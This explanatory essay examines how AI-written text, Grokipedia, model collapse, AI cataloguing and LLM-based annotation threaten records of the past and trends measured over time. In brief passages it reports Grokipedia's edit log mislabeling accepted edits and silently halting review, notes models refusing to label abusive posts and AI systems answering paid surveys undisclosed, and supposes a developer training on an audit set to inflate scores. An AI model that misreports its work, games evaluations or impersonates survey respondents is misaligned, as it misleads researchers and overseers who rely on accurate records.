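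That leaves Americans heavily dependent on one nonprofit, the Internet Archive. Engadget's *The Internet Archive's workers are unionizing* reports that a cyberattack in 2024 took the Wayback Machine offline for weeks. When the Internet Archive checked Pew's addresses, it didn't include copies held by smaller web archives, so the share of pages that are gone without a copy anywhere may be a little below 10%.

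Even so, far more survives from 2025 than from any year in the age of paper. Rosenberg and colleagues reconstructed a cod stock from logbooks covering eight years of one town's fishing, while a historian of the 2020s will have a trillion web pages to start from. Techdirt warns that this historian will find content farms and conspiracy sites but no *New York Times*. That is unlikely for the *Times*, which has its own archive and plenty of readers who would notice if it vanished, but more plausible for a small-town paper. A growing share of what the archives save may also be AI-written text.

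Publishers could let an archive copy everything now and show it to the public later. A Techdirt reader who runs several websites suggests such an embargo and already has similar arrangements with some scholars. This would keep articles away from AI companies while the articles have commercial value, and a baseline record usually becomes valuable only decades later. But an embargoed copy, like one available only in a reading room, does little for ordinary readers in the meantime. They would keep comparing the present with whatever their search engine or assistant can find.

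## Does AI-written material contaminate the record or open it up?

Search engines and assistants can now find a lot of AI-written text, and errors in that text can spread to other sources. If a model gets a fact wrong and someone publishes its answer, an encyclopedia or news site may repeat the error. Another model may then find it in a search or learn it in training. Circular citation occurs when an encyclopedia cites a news article that took the claim from the encyclopedia. A reader who checks the reference finds the same error and mistakes it for confirmation.

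People have also contaminated the record without AI. In 2008 an American student added a nickname he had made up, "Brazilian aardvark", to Wikipedia's article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon. British newspapers used the nickname, and Wikipedia later cited one of them as the source for it, as Eric Randall reported in *The New Yorker* in 2014.

The AI cases below cover only part of such a loop. *ChatGPT cites Elon Musk’s Grokipedia as source multiple times*, in The Indian Express, describes a *Guardian* test in which GPT-5.2 cited Grokipedia, xAI's AI-written encyclopedia, nine times while answering more than a dozen questions. GPT-5.2 also repeated a debunked claim about the historian Richard Evans's work as an expert witness in a trial involving the Holocaust denier David Irving. The loop would close if someone published one of those answers and Grokipedia then cited it.

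The original error can also come from people. DiResta writes in *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities* that Grokipedia's first entry about her accused her Stanford team of censoring 22 million tweets during the 2020 election. The claim was false, and people were already repeating it before Grokipedia existed.

### How does Grokipedia differ from Wikipedia?

Grokipedia launched on 27 October 2025 with about 885,000 articles and had over 6 million by August 2026. DiResta and Robertson (2026) report in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone* that xAI's model Grok drafts the articles and decides when to change them. Readers can only suggest changes through a form. In the first few months, the median suggestion got a decision in about three minutes.

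Much of Grokipedia's text came from Wikipedia. *What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025) compared nearly all of Grokipedia's launch articles with their Wikipedia versions and found that 56% carried a notice saying they were adapted from Wikipedia. Some articles without the notice also copied Wikipedia word for word. The article on an Indian power station reproduced Wikipedia's mistake "Commissioned on 1996".

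Yet Grokipedia cited Wikipedia and its sister sites only 445 times, about once in every 100,000 citations. Someone who checks a Wikipedia claim against Grokipedia could easily mistake a copy for an independent source.

Where Grokipedia did choose its own sources, it chose worse ones on average:

| | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to sources that Wikipedia editors call generally reliable | 12.7% | 7.7% |
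| Citations to sources they call generally unreliable | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Articles citing at least one source they have blacklisted | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| Citations to sites with high reliability scores from outside researchers | 27.4% | 21.3% |

The first three rows favour Wikipedia because its editors drew up the list, and Triedman does part-time contract work for a Wikimedia company. But the outside scores also favour Wikipedia. *Epistemic Substitution* (2025) also found that Grokipedia cited proportionally fewer academic and news sources, and fewer sources per 1,000 words. The pattern held in a sample of 200 core articles from September 2026.

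Other comparisons covered politics. Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, had four language models judge 1,394 pairs of articles about members of government. All four, including Grok, rated Grokipedia less neutral than Wikipedia. They judged that Grokipedia favoured economically right-wing politicians and that Wikipedia favoured socially liberal ones. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026) found that Grokipedia moved Republicans' biographies to the right but, on average, did not move Democrats'. Neither comparison shows whether Grokipedia makes the past look more like the present, for example in its descriptions of living conditions.

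Grokipedia's public edit log is a more direct problem for anyone who wants to reconstruct a baseline. DiResta and Robertson found that a mass rewrite in March 2026 had apparently relabeled many accepted edits as rejected. The log for the actress Prunella Scales now lists nine of ten early edits as rejected, although the article seems to include them.

They also found that Grokipedia had stopped processing edits around 24 April. To check whether the text was changing anyway, they compared Wayback Machine copies of about 480 articles from before and after that date and found no changes. They could only check this by using an outside archive. Grok started reviewing articles and suggestions again in September, according to CHIP Online's Turkish report *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026).

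Other companies' assistants cite Grokipedia, though far less often than Wikipedia. When the marketing company Ahrefs ran 13.6 million prompts through ChatGPT, Grokipedia appeared in about 2% of the responses and English Wikipedia in about 21%, according to The News International's *ChatGPT and Google Gemini increasingly cite Elon Musk’s Grokipedia*. Another firm, Profound, estimated that Grokipedia made up only 0.01–0.02% of ChatGPT's daily citations. The first figure is a share of responses and the second is a share of citations, and neither measures how often an ordinary user encounters Grokipedia.

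Storyboard18 reports in *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia begins surfacing in AI citations, raising accuracy concerns* that AI assistants mostly use Grokipedia for niche factual questions. As with planted propaganda, few other pages could correct an error on such questions.

### How much of the web is AI-written?

Two large studies give very different estimates of how much of the web is written with AI, although both used pages from Common Crawl and a detector called Open Pangram. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, found signs of AI writing or substantial AI editing on 10% of English pages in July 2026. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimated 24% for pages in all languages in August and 33% for English pages alone.

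A detector flags some human text and misses some AI text. If it flags a fraction F of all pages, wrongly flags a fraction a of the human pages and catches a fraction s of the AI pages, the true AI share is (F − a)/(s − a). Pew Research Center, which published the lower figure, reported F without this correction. Its detector setting flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, presumably almost all by mistake. Visokay and colleagues found that Open Pangram caught about 72.5% of fully AI-written English text in tests on text outside its training data. With these values, Pew's 10% becomes about 12.6%.

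Visokay and colleagues also left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of text, which made up 42% of what Common Crawl had collected. If none of those pages had shown signs of AI, leaving them out would raise the corrected figure to about 22%. The rest of the gap may come from the detector's settings. They used a setting that flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022, so it probably also picked up more of the lightly edited text.

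They corrected for these false alarms, but their published range of 22.9–24.4% looks too narrow. They used a second detector on pages with English text, and their own analysis suggests it did little better than chance there. The estimate therefore depends heavily on one detector, and they had to partly assume its accuracy on today's AI text.

The rise in AI-written material is much clearer than its level, since both studies found a steep increase after ChatGPT's release. Visokay and colleagues put the share at 29.5% on .com sites but only about 6% on .gov and .edu sites. Nearly four fifths of the overall increase came from the websites with the fewest important links pointing to them, such as those of small businesses and local clubs. Government pages therefore seem less affected than the sites where people record everyday local life.

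An AI-written page about 2015 may be accurate, and it leaves pages written in 2015 unchanged, but it can make them harder to find. In the fish stock example, this would lower w, the weight of the original record, without any record disappearing.

Wikipedia's editors have caught some of the worst material. *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff, 2024) examined 2,909 English articles created in August 2024. The commercial detector GPTZero flagged 5.4% of them at a setting that wrongly flagged at most 1% of older articles, so at least about 4.4% were probably AI-written. The paper did not estimate how many AI articles the detector missed.

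One user in the sample changed the listed outcome of an Albanian conflict from "Mixed Results" to "Victory", then created a new article on the conflict that two detectors identified as AI-written. Wikipedia's editors removed the flagged articles and banned the user. An AI-written history can still do harm before anyone deletes it, because other sites may already have copied it.

### Would models forget rare events?

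AI text also affects later models, which learn from the web. In 2024 Shumailov and colleagues described model collapse in *Nature*, which happens when each model trains on the output of the one before. Rare cases disappear first. *Context Collapse* (2026), a review of this research, describes performance worsening over generations until a model is effectively useless.

A simple calculation shows why rare cases disappear first. Suppose one text in 1,000 mentions a certain flood. A model learns from these texts and writes 1,000 new ones, each with a 0.1% chance of mentioning the flood. The chance that none of them does is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If that happens, the next model can't learn about the flood. If each new model trains only on the previous one's 1,000 texts, the chance that the flood has disappeared is about 73% after five generations and 84% after ten. A flood mentioned in 100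 of the original 1,000 texts would almost certainly still be mentioned after ten generations.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in 2024 that collapse depends on throwing the original data away. If developers keep the old texts and add the new ones, the errors stay limited. In the example, the one original text about the flood stays in the training data forever, though after ten generations it might be one text among 11,000, and a model could still learn it badly.

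This is closer to what developers do. According to OpenAI's public summary of GPT-6 Astra's training content, for example, the company used text from earlier models alongside web pages collected since 2013. A company that already has the old data would have little reason to replace all of it every time.

Later theory mostly supports the reply but complicates it. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) argues that replacing all real data with synthetic data must lead to collapse, while keeping even 1% real data changes the outcome. *Context Collapse* reports a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving. These results are compatible, since a model can stop improving without getting steadily worse.

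Larger experiments are more reassuring about average quality than about rare facts. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found that a single round of training on synthetic text need not harm a model, and that some kinds can help when mixed in suitable proportions. But textbook-style synthetic text did show patterns like model collapse, and synthetic text contained a narrower range of word sequences even where it helped. A model could therefore score better overall and still reproduce fewer facts about a local flood.

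The effect on baselines depends on how little people have written about something, rather than on how rarely it happened. Cod were abundant on the Scotian Shelf in 1852, but very few pages give that year's estimate. A model that lost the estimate would probably fall back on the 1980s, which far more people have written about. Losing rare cases would then make accounts of the past more like the present, as the baseline argument requires. The problem would be much smaller for a famous disaster in an otherwise quiet century, because many people have written about it.

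Andrew Peterson's "knowledge collapse" model, also from 2024, applies the problem to people instead of machines. People choose between an AI source that is easy to use but mostly gives them common knowledge, and a search that takes more effort but covers the full range. If enough people choose the AI source, public knowledge narrows even though the rare material still exists. Keeping the original training data doesn't prevent this. AI can also help by making rare material easier to find.

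### Can AI open up neglected archives?

Most people will never read a handwritten record in an archive, even if it survives intact. AI can make these records searchable by turning photographs of their pages into text. The US National Archives did this for the 1950 census, which it published in April 2022. The census has more than 6 million pages and covers about 150 million people. AI read the handwritten names to create an index, which the public could correct. When the Archives released the 1940 census ten years earlier, there was no name index, so volunteers had to make one.

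A census can correct a shifted baseline because it shows which jobs ordinary people had and how many of them shared a home. But a name index mostly helps people look for relatives. To find out how common a job was, a researcher needs a transcription of the rest of the page.

A transcription with errors can still be useful. If a model misreads 5% of characters and its errors are independent, it gets a seven-letter name completely right about 70% of the time (0.95⁷), so an exact search misses about three mentions in ten. But if the name occurs three times in a document, the search finds at least one mention 97% of the time, and the reader can then check the photograph.

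Numbers need more care. At the same error rate, nearly one in five four-digit numbers would contain a mistake, and a wrong digit looks as plausible as the right one. Random mistakes would partly cancel out across thousands of logbook entries, but a model that regularly read 1 as 7 would create a false trend if captains' handwriting changed over the years. Models that guess unclear letters from context can also turn a rare surname into a common one, which is another way rare cases can be lost. In this case, though, the original page still exists, so anyone who doubts the transcription can check it.

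Translation could help as much as transcription, since chatbots tend to rely on English sources even for questions in Hindi. Brooks and colleagues found one major contributor to Italian Wikipedia who had translated 57 articles from French. A detector flagged the translations as AI-written, so counts of AI text include some work that spreads knowledge. But when a translator copies an error into five languages, readers may mistake the copies for independent sources that agree.

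### Who describes the documents?

People usually find documents in an archive by searching its catalogue. Many boxes have only a short description because archivists lack the time to describe every item. If AI writes the descriptions, it influences which documents people find.

An AI description of a schooner's logbook doesn't alter the logbook, but it affects who finds it. Suppose the description reads "maritime records, Massachusetts, 1850s". That is accurate, but someone searching for cod catches won't find the logbook. A description that mentions cod, daily catches and the Scotian Shelf would bring it to a fisheries scientist who had never heard of Beverly.

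Human cataloguers also make such choices and have their own blind spots. AI should be judged against the catalogue people would otherwise have, which is often very sparse. If archivists have described 1,000 of an archive's 10,000 letters, readers can find at most 1,000 by subject. If AI describes all 10,000 and includes the right subject 80% of the time, readers can find 8,000.

That is a large gain even with 2,000 failures, if the failures are spread evenly. If the model fails mainly on letters in a regional dialect, a historian could conclude that people in that region rarely wrote about hunger. If hundreds of archives used the same model, they would all have the same gap, whereas human cataloguers tend to miss different things.

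An archive can limit the damage with little effort by labelling AI descriptions, dating them and keeping the older ones. It can also have archivists describe a random sample of letters without seeing the AI descriptions, then compare the two. If the AI missed hunger in half of the sampled letters that mention it, the historian would know not to trust the search count.

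## Can language models measure social change reliably over time?

A search that misses half of an archive's letters about hunger can still show whether hunger got worse, as long as it misses about half in every decade. But if one model described the older letters and a better one described the newer letters, hunger will seem to increase even if it didn't, which is another case of instrument drift.

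The best-known precedent is Google Flu Trends, which used people's searches to estimate the share of US doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer et al., 2014) reports that its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from late August 2011. In early 2013, they were more than double the official figure from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

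Lazer and colleagues think changes to Google's search engine are a more likely cause of the errors than a media panic about flu, which some people blamed. A panic in one season can't explain two years of errors. In June 2011 Google began to suggest additional searches, so someone who typed in "flu" might go on to search for treatments. Searches for flu treatments closely tracked the tool's errors, and the long run of overestimates began about two months after the change. This isn't proof, because Google never published the 45 search terms the tool used.

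Some of the tool's errors came from how Google chose the search terms, not from drift. Google had picked them from 50 million candidates to match only 1,152 data points, so some tracked winter rather than flu. The first version completely missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which didn't follow the usual season.

The CDC kept collecting its own reports, which exposed Google's overestimates and could also have been used to correct them. When Lazer and colleagues combined Google's estimates with slightly old CDC data, the average error fell by more than half. A measure that drifts can still be useful if someone keeps checking it against a steadier one.

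### How can an update turn a rise into a fall?

Researchers now use language models to measure things that nobody counted at the time. For example, a researcher who wants to find out whether online debate has become more hostile might collect posts from each year, prompt a model to label each one as hostile or not, and plot the share of hostile posts by year.

Many of these models run on a company's servers. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) warns that such models may change without notice and that older versions may become unavailable. It doesn't measure how much an update changes the labels a model assigns.

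In *Validating Large Language Model Annotations*, Hansen (2026), an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, reports a small test in which four models from 2024 and 2025 labeled the tone of five passages about finance. The models agreed on every passage when they had three labels to choose from (positive, neutral and negative), but not when they had five. Claude 4.5 Sonnet labeled a bank's warning about an economic downturn "negative", the older Claude 3 Haiku labeled it "mostly negative" and a small Llama model labeled it "neutral". A researcher who switched from Haiku to Sonnet halfway through a study could have concluded that banks had become gloomier when only the model had changed.

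Suppose 20% of posts are hostile in one year and 30% a few years later. In the first year, a language model catches 90% of the hostile posts and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. It flags 18% of all posts correctly (0.9 × 20%) and 8% by mistake (0.1 × 80%), so a researcher using it reports that 26% of posts are hostile.

The provider then replaces it with a more cautious model, which catches 60% of the hostile posts and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. For the later year, the researcher reports that 21.5% of posts are hostile (0.6 × 30% + 0.05 × 70%). Hostility has risen by 10 points, but the chart shows a fall of 4.5 points. The new model seems to work properly because it labels about 85% of the posts correctly.

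| | Earlier year (true share 20%) | Later year (true share 30%) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, then new model | 26% | 21.5% | −4.5 points |
| Old model for both years | 26% | 34% | +8 points |
| New model for both years | 16% | 21.5% | +5.5 points |

Either model would have shown a rise if the researcher had used it for both years. The simplest fix is therefore to run the new model on the old posts too, if someone has kept them. This works because a new model changes the labels without changing the posts. Google Flu Trends had no such fix, because changes to the search engine probably altered what people searched for.

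Even a steady model understates the change, because its errors dilute it. The reported change equals the true change multiplied by the difference between the catch rate and the false-flag rate, which is 0.8 for the old model and 0.55 for the new one. To recover the true share, the researcher can use the same formula that corrects the results of AI-text detectors:

true share = (reported share − false-flag rate) / (catch rate − false-flag rate)

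For the later year, this gives (21.5% − 5%) / (60% − 5%) = 30%. The formula works only if the researcher knows both rates, and a mistake in either can change the estimate substantially. A researcher who believed the new model caught 70% of hostile posts would get about 25%, while one who believed it caught 50% would get about 37%.

### How often do the labels lead to wrong conclusions?

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, used 18 language models to repeat 37 labelling tasks from 21 published social science studies. With the resulting 13 million labels, they tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos express more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They then checked whether each conclusion matched the one from the reference labels, which in most such studies come from people.

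Using the leading models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses, and using the smallest ones did so for half. The most common mistake was missing a real difference. The risk of a wrong conclusion varied by task, from 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for classifying ideology with some models.

Large differences mostly survived, while error rates approached 70% for results close to the threshold of statistical significance. We therefore can't conclude that a third of published findings based on language models are wrong. Comparing 2005 with 2025 is also safer than comparing 2024 with 2025, because a slow trend produces a large difference only over many years. But Baumann and colleagues didn't test what happens when the model changes partway through a series, which would add another source of error.

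The largest models the researchers tested had at least 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and more capable models have come out since. Better models lower the risk, but probably not by enough. A model's accuracy accounted for only 8% of the explained variation in risk, and the choice of prompt accounted for less than 1%.

The figure for prompts is surprising, because other studies have found that wording matters a great deal. Liu (2026), in *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, wrote 20 prompts with the same meaning and used each to sort 500 questions by the type of answer they called for, such as a person or a place. GPT-4o mini's accuracy ranged from 54.6% to 80.8% depending on the prompt, and Llama 3.1 8B's from 39.2% to 75.6%. Results varied much less across prompts when the task was to rate the truth of political claims. Both models are small and date from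 2024.

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft on business strategy research, reports that small choices such as the prompt or the model can shift results by 12 to 85 percentage points.

These findings are compatible. On average, the wording of the prompt may matter less than whether the task is to detect humour or ideology, but a researcher who tries several wordings can still pick the one with the most convenient result. With the models and prompts that Baumann and colleagues tested, a researcher could have produced a false effect for 94.4% of the hypotheses where no effect existed, and reversed a real one in 68.3% of cases. Researchers can easily keep the prompt the same throughout a time series. Liu also proposes using several prompts and taking a majority vote. Liu reports that using ten prompts cut the variation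 by 90%, but this costs ten times as much and can't remove an error that all the prompts share.

Camuffo and colleagues point out that a model with 95% accuracy can still bias a study if its mistakes are related to what the researcher is studying. In a time series, this happens whenever the model makes more mistakes in some years than in others.

### Do researchers check their models?

Leading journals have so far published only a few studies that use language models to measure social concepts. Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026), in *Validating LLMs in social science*, searched eight leading journals for such papers from 2022 to September 2025 and found 27, which included 50 measurement tasks. The model labelled or coded data in 47 of the tasks and simulated survey respondents in the other three.

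For eight of the 50 tasks, the papers reported no check of the model's output, and five of those tasks contributed to a paper's main analysis. For most of the others, researchers compared the model's output with human labels or with another program. These comparisons varied in quality, and in one of the weaker ones researchers had human labels for only 50 of 68,000 posts.

A sample of 50 posts can be too small. If 20% of posts are hostile, the sample will contain about ten hostile ones. A model that catches nine of them could have a true catch rate from about 56% to nearly 100%, so the researcher couldn't tell the old model in the example from its replacement.

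Desai and colleagues also found that many papers left out the exact prompt or the model version, which makes the series hard to extend later. In 29 tasks, the prompt named the concept without defining it, for example by using the word "offensive" with no explanation of what makes a post offensive. The labels then depend on the model's own standard, which may change when the model is replaced. Adding a long definition isn't a sure remedy, since Desai and colleagues cite research in which long definitions sometimes made a model's labels worse.

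Some papers discarded texts that the model refused to label, which could create a false trend. If a new version of the model refuses to label the most abusive posts and the researcher drops them, hostility will seem to fall.

Hansen proposes a way to check a model's labels when reliable human labels aren't available. The model labels a passage, say as negative, and then writes many new negative passages on the same topic. If these are similar enough to the original, the label passes. Before this test, the model must correctly label its own negative passages as negative, and the passages it writes for different labels must differ clearly.

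With Claude 4.5 Sonnet, all five of Hansen's passages passed the check for simple tone, though one only just, with a similarity score of 0.623 against a pass mark of 0.621. Three of the five failed when the model judged whether the text was clear or vague. The check can warn researchers against using a model for a task it does badly. But two versions of a model could both pass and still disagree about where rudeness becomes hostility, so the check doesn't replace a direct comparison between versions.

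### What if the model never changes?

A frozen model is an exact version that is stored and never updated, so that researchers can run it again later. Researchers can store downloadable models themselves, but they depend on the company to keep old versions of a commercial model available. Fang and colleagues add that the same model can produce different output under different settings and computing environments, so researchers need to record these as well.

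Freezing a model prevents unannounced updates, but changes in people's language can distort the trend just as much. Suppose the researcher in the example keeps the old model, but people start to use insults that it fails to detect. Once its catch rate drops below about 63%, the rise in hostility disappears from the chart. At a catch rate of 50%, measured hostility falls from 26% in the earlier year to 22% in the later one.

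Bhargava, Jespersen and colleagues (2025), in *Impacts of Racial Bias in Historical Training Data for News AI*, found signs of this in a text classifier, a much simpler tool than today's language models. The classifier had been trained on *New York Times* articles from 1987 to 2007 to assign topic labels, one of which was "blacks". The researchers tested it on four stories about the Black Lives Matter movement. Three scored between 0.65 and 0.77 for that label, well above the threshold of 0.2, but the fourth, which mostly used the abbreviation "BLM", scored 0.02.

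*How dated social beliefs enter modern news analysis through AI tools* (Savage, 2025), a summary by Media Cloud, one of the organisations involved, reports that the classifier entirely missed stories that used only "BLM". That conclusion rests on one article. Slightly broader evidence comes from 437 articles in news outlets that serve Black communities. Among the articles the classifier labelled "blacks", those from these outlets scored lower than those from the other collections. A count based on this tool could therefore show coverage of Black Americans declining when only the vocabulary had changed.

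Researchers can guard against both problems by keeping a fixed audit set of texts that people have already labelled and testing every new model version on it before use. If the set contained 200 hostile posts, the old model in the example would identify about 180 and the new one only about 120, so the researcher would notice the switch immediately. Repeating the test every month would also reveal unannounced updates.

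The audit set has to stay private, because a developer could otherwise train a model on it to make the model look better than it is. The set also goes out of date, since one from 2020 contains no insults that first appeared in 2026. Researchers can add new posts each year and keep the old ones for comparison.

Old texts cause a different problem, because a current model's training data include what happened next. The model might rate a bank's reassuring statement from 2007 as alarming because its training data describe the crash of 2008. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, discuss this problem mainly for studies that test whether text can predict later events. The results are valid only if the model wasn't trained on the texts or outcomes in the test, and Ludwig and colleagues found signs that models had trained on datasets economists use. One solution is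 to use a model trained only on text written before a known date.

Language models built for a particular period would be good for finding out how a statement sounded when it was written, though earlier periods have much less digitised text to train them on. They are less suitable for measuring change. If a researcher used a 1990 model for texts from 1990 and a 2000 model for texts from 2000, any difference in the results could come from the models or the texts.

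### How much can a human-labelled sample correct?

Ludwig and colleagues argue that researchers who use a model's labels to estimate a relationship or a trend must also collect some human labels. In examples from finance and politics that used the model's labels alone, the choice of model or prompt could change an estimate's size, statistical significance or even sign. Researchers can use the human labels to measure the model's errors and correct for them.

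In the simplest correction, people label a random sample of 500 posts from the later year. If they label 30% of the sample hostile and the model classifies 21.5% of it as hostile, the researcher adds the 8.5-point gap to the model's figure for all posts. This works even if nobody knows why the model is wrong. But the researcher needs a new sample for each period, because the gap may change.

In this example, the correction saves only a modest amount of human labeling. With 500 human labels and no model, the margin of error is about 4 points either way. Adding the new model's labels for a very large number of posts reduces it to about 3.4 points, or to about 2.7 with the more accurate old model. Ludwig and colleagues describe language models as amplifiers of human labels rather than substitutes for them.

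Baumann and colleagues are less enthusiastic. They tested 21 ways of reducing errors and found that statistical corrections brought false positives down to the normal level but increased the share of real effects missed by up to 60 percentage points. Using as few as 100 human labels alone often protected better against false positives than mixing human and model labels without a correction. The two teams mostly agree that a correction can remove a model's bias but can't make a small human sample very precise.

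Measuring slow changes precisely takes many human labels. The jump from 20% to 30% would be clear from 500 human labels in each year, without any model. For a rise from 20% to 22%, people would have to label more than 3,000 posts in each year to bring the margin of error down to the size of the change. Research on shifting baselines often concerns changes this small. Because they require so much human labeling, researchers are most tempted to rely on uncorrected model labels for these changes, even though the labels are least reliable there.

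### Do human labels stay the same?

Human standards can drift too. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed participants 1,000 dots, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each one was blue. After the first 200 dots, the researchers made blue dots rarer for some participants. Those participants began to call dots blue that they had earlier judged not to be blue.

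The effect persisted when participants knew that blue dots would become rarer, and even when the researchers paid them to be consistent. When blue dots became more common instead, people's idea of blue narrowed. In two further experiments, participants were more likely to see neutral faces as threatening when threatening faces became rare, and more likely to reject ambiguous research proposals when clearly unethical ones became rare.

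If people judge hostile posts the same way, labellers who work through the years in order will understate any change, because their own baseline for hostility will shift. They will stop counting mild insults as hostile when hostility rises, and start counting them when it falls.

The direction of the shift isn't certain, though. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) point out that studies of visual search usually find the opposite, that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. The dot experiments took place in a laboratory, and the first had only 21 participants. They show that people's standards can move within a single session, but they don't measure how far professional labellers' standards move over ten years.

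Researchers can reduce this effect by hiding the dates and shuffling posts from all years, so that the mix of years stays the same throughout the job. If they later add new posts to the series, labellers need to judge some of the old posts again alongside the new ones. Language models have an advantage because researchers can send each post in a separate request. The model then has no earlier posts to compare it with, so its standard can't shift during the job.

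Some of the labels credited to humans may come from language models. Hansen cites a 2023 estimate that 33–46% of crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay, use language models for their work. Researchers who check a model against crowd workers' labels may therefore be partly checking it against other models. If the models make the same mistakes, the check will overstate the accuracy of the model being tested.

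### What if AI wrote the posts or answered the survey?

Even if a model labels every text correctly, the measured trend can be wrong when AI wrote some of the texts. Suppose people wrote all the posts in the earlier year, and 20% were hostile. In the later year, 30% of human posts are hostile, but AI wrote a quarter of all posts and none of those are hostile. Only 22.5% of all posts are then hostile, so hostility appears to have risen by 2.5 points, although it rose by 10 points in posts written by people.

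The 22.5% figure is accurate for the share of hostile posts people see, but it badly understates how much more hostile human writers have become. Researchers could use a detector to remove the AI posts, but detectors make mistakes too, and new models may be harder to detect. Researchers would then have to keep both the detector and the tool that measures hostility consistent over time.

Online surveys face a similar problem, because many pay participants, who could have AI fill in the questionnaires. Khatiwada and colleagues, for example, discarded some written answers from their study of rewritten news because AI had clearly produced them. Multiple-choice answers are harder to screen because they contain no writing to check for signs of AI.

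AI respondents distort survey questions about rare experiences the most. Suppose that 1% of people have had an experience, but 10% of the respondents are AI systems and half of those answer yes. The survey result would be 5.9%, almost six times the true figure. If the AI systems all answered no, it would be 0.9%. If the share of AI respondents grows every year, the distortion also grows and looks like a trend.

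AI respondents may also distort results in the same direction. Desai and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Bisbee and others in which a language model's survey answers overstated affective polarization. If undisclosed AI respondents do the same, a growing number of them would make a country seem increasingly divided even if people's feelings hadn't changed. Paid surveys that anyone can join are the most vulnerable. Official household surveys are harder to fill with AI responses because their organizers choose whom to ask.

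## Are official statistics and institutional records protected?

In probability sampling, a statistical office draws households at random, each with a known chance of selection, so it can calculate how far its estimate is likely to be from the truth. That calculation isn't possible for a web survey that anyone can join.

The US unemployment rate comes from such a survey, the Current Population Survey. It has been the official source since 1942, according to The Census Project's *FRN for the Current Population Survey 2026 Field Test* (2026). The Census Bureau runs it for the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). BLS's *CPS Response Rates* explains that interviewers try to reach about 60,000 households a month and ask standard questions about work and job hunting in one particular week. Each household gets eight monthly interviews over 16 months.

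Definitions matter as much as the sample. The BLS counts people without a job as unemployed only if they are looking for one or waiting to be recalled from a layoff. If it began counting everyone who had given up looking, the unemployment rate would jump without anybody losing a job. The questions have changed relatively little, and monthly rates go back to 1948, according to *Federal Statistics* (2026), an audit by GAO, which checks federal agencies for Congress. The BLS also publishes its methods, so outsiders can see when it changes one.

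Statistical offices sometimes have to change a method, and when they do, they need to run the old and new versions side by side for a period. If measured unemployment is 4.5% under the old method and 4.9% under the new one for the same months, researchers know that the 0.4-point difference comes from the method. Without the overlap, they might mistake it for a rise in unemployment.

### Checking a remembered figure

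An office also has to keep what it published at the time. Suppose somebody remembers that US unemployment was 4.3% in March 2026. A reader can check this in three steps:

1. Open the jobs report for that month. The BLS stores each report at an address containing its release date, as with its *Employment Situation News Release* (2026) of 4 December.
2. Look up the month in ALFRED, a database at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis that keeps every value ever published, with the date it came out.
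3. Check that the person means the same thing by "unemployment" as the BLS does.

The memory is right here, since *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) gives 4.3% as the released figure. The second step matters less for unemployment than for other series. According to *Forecasting in the Fog* (2026), the BLS revises each unemployment figure 1.9 times on average, mostly because of yearly updates to the seasonal adjustment. The average is 12.9 times for the number of jobs and 10.3 for GDP.

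According to the Government Accountability Office, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) first reported 187,000 new jobs for July 2023, then revised the figure to 157,000, 236,000, 184,000 and 148,000. Someone who remembers 187,000 and someone who looks up 148,000 today are both quoting the BLS correctly. Late replies from employers caused the first two changes, and unemployment insurance records, which cover about 97% of jobs, led to the last two. The widest gap between these figures (88,000) is smaller than the early estimates' margin of error of about 130,000. So a changed figure isn't evidence of tampering, but a reader who sees only the latest version can't tell what people believed in August 2023.

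There is no official US unemployment rate for October 2025. Miller and Pitts (2026) report in *More than Missing Data* that officials cancelled the October release of the household survey during that autumn's government shutdown. An assistant that gives an official rate for that month has therefore made it up or taken it from somewhere else.

### Why do fewer people answer?

Even a well-designed survey depends on people agreeing to take part, and fewer of them do.

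| Survey | Earlier response rate | Later response rate |
|---|---|---|
| US household survey | 87% (2015) | 64% (November 2025) |
| US employer survey | 62% (2015) | 42% (2025) |
| UK Labour Force Survey | 39% (2019) | 13% (2023) |

Brookings' *Why did people stop responding to federal economic surveys* gives the 64% figure and describes it as the lowest rate in recent history. That month followed the shutdown, so part of the fall may have been temporary, but GAO reports that the rate had already dropped to 69% by September. The British figures come from City AM's *New labour force survey could be delayed to 2027 amid falling participation*.

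According to the BLS, the main reasons Americans don't take part in surveys are that they have privacy concerns, are hard for interviewers to reach, or are unavailable. AI didn't start the decline in participation, which began years before ChatGPT.

A falling response rate can create a false trend in a survey. If people who don't answer differ from those who do, the survey's error equals the share who don't answer multiplied by the gap between the two groups. Suppose the true unemployment rate stays at 5%, and the rate among people who don't answer is always 2 points higher than among those who do. If the response rate falls from 87% to 64%, the survey's unemployment rate drops from about 4.7% to 4.3%, so unemployment appears to have fallen by almost half a point.

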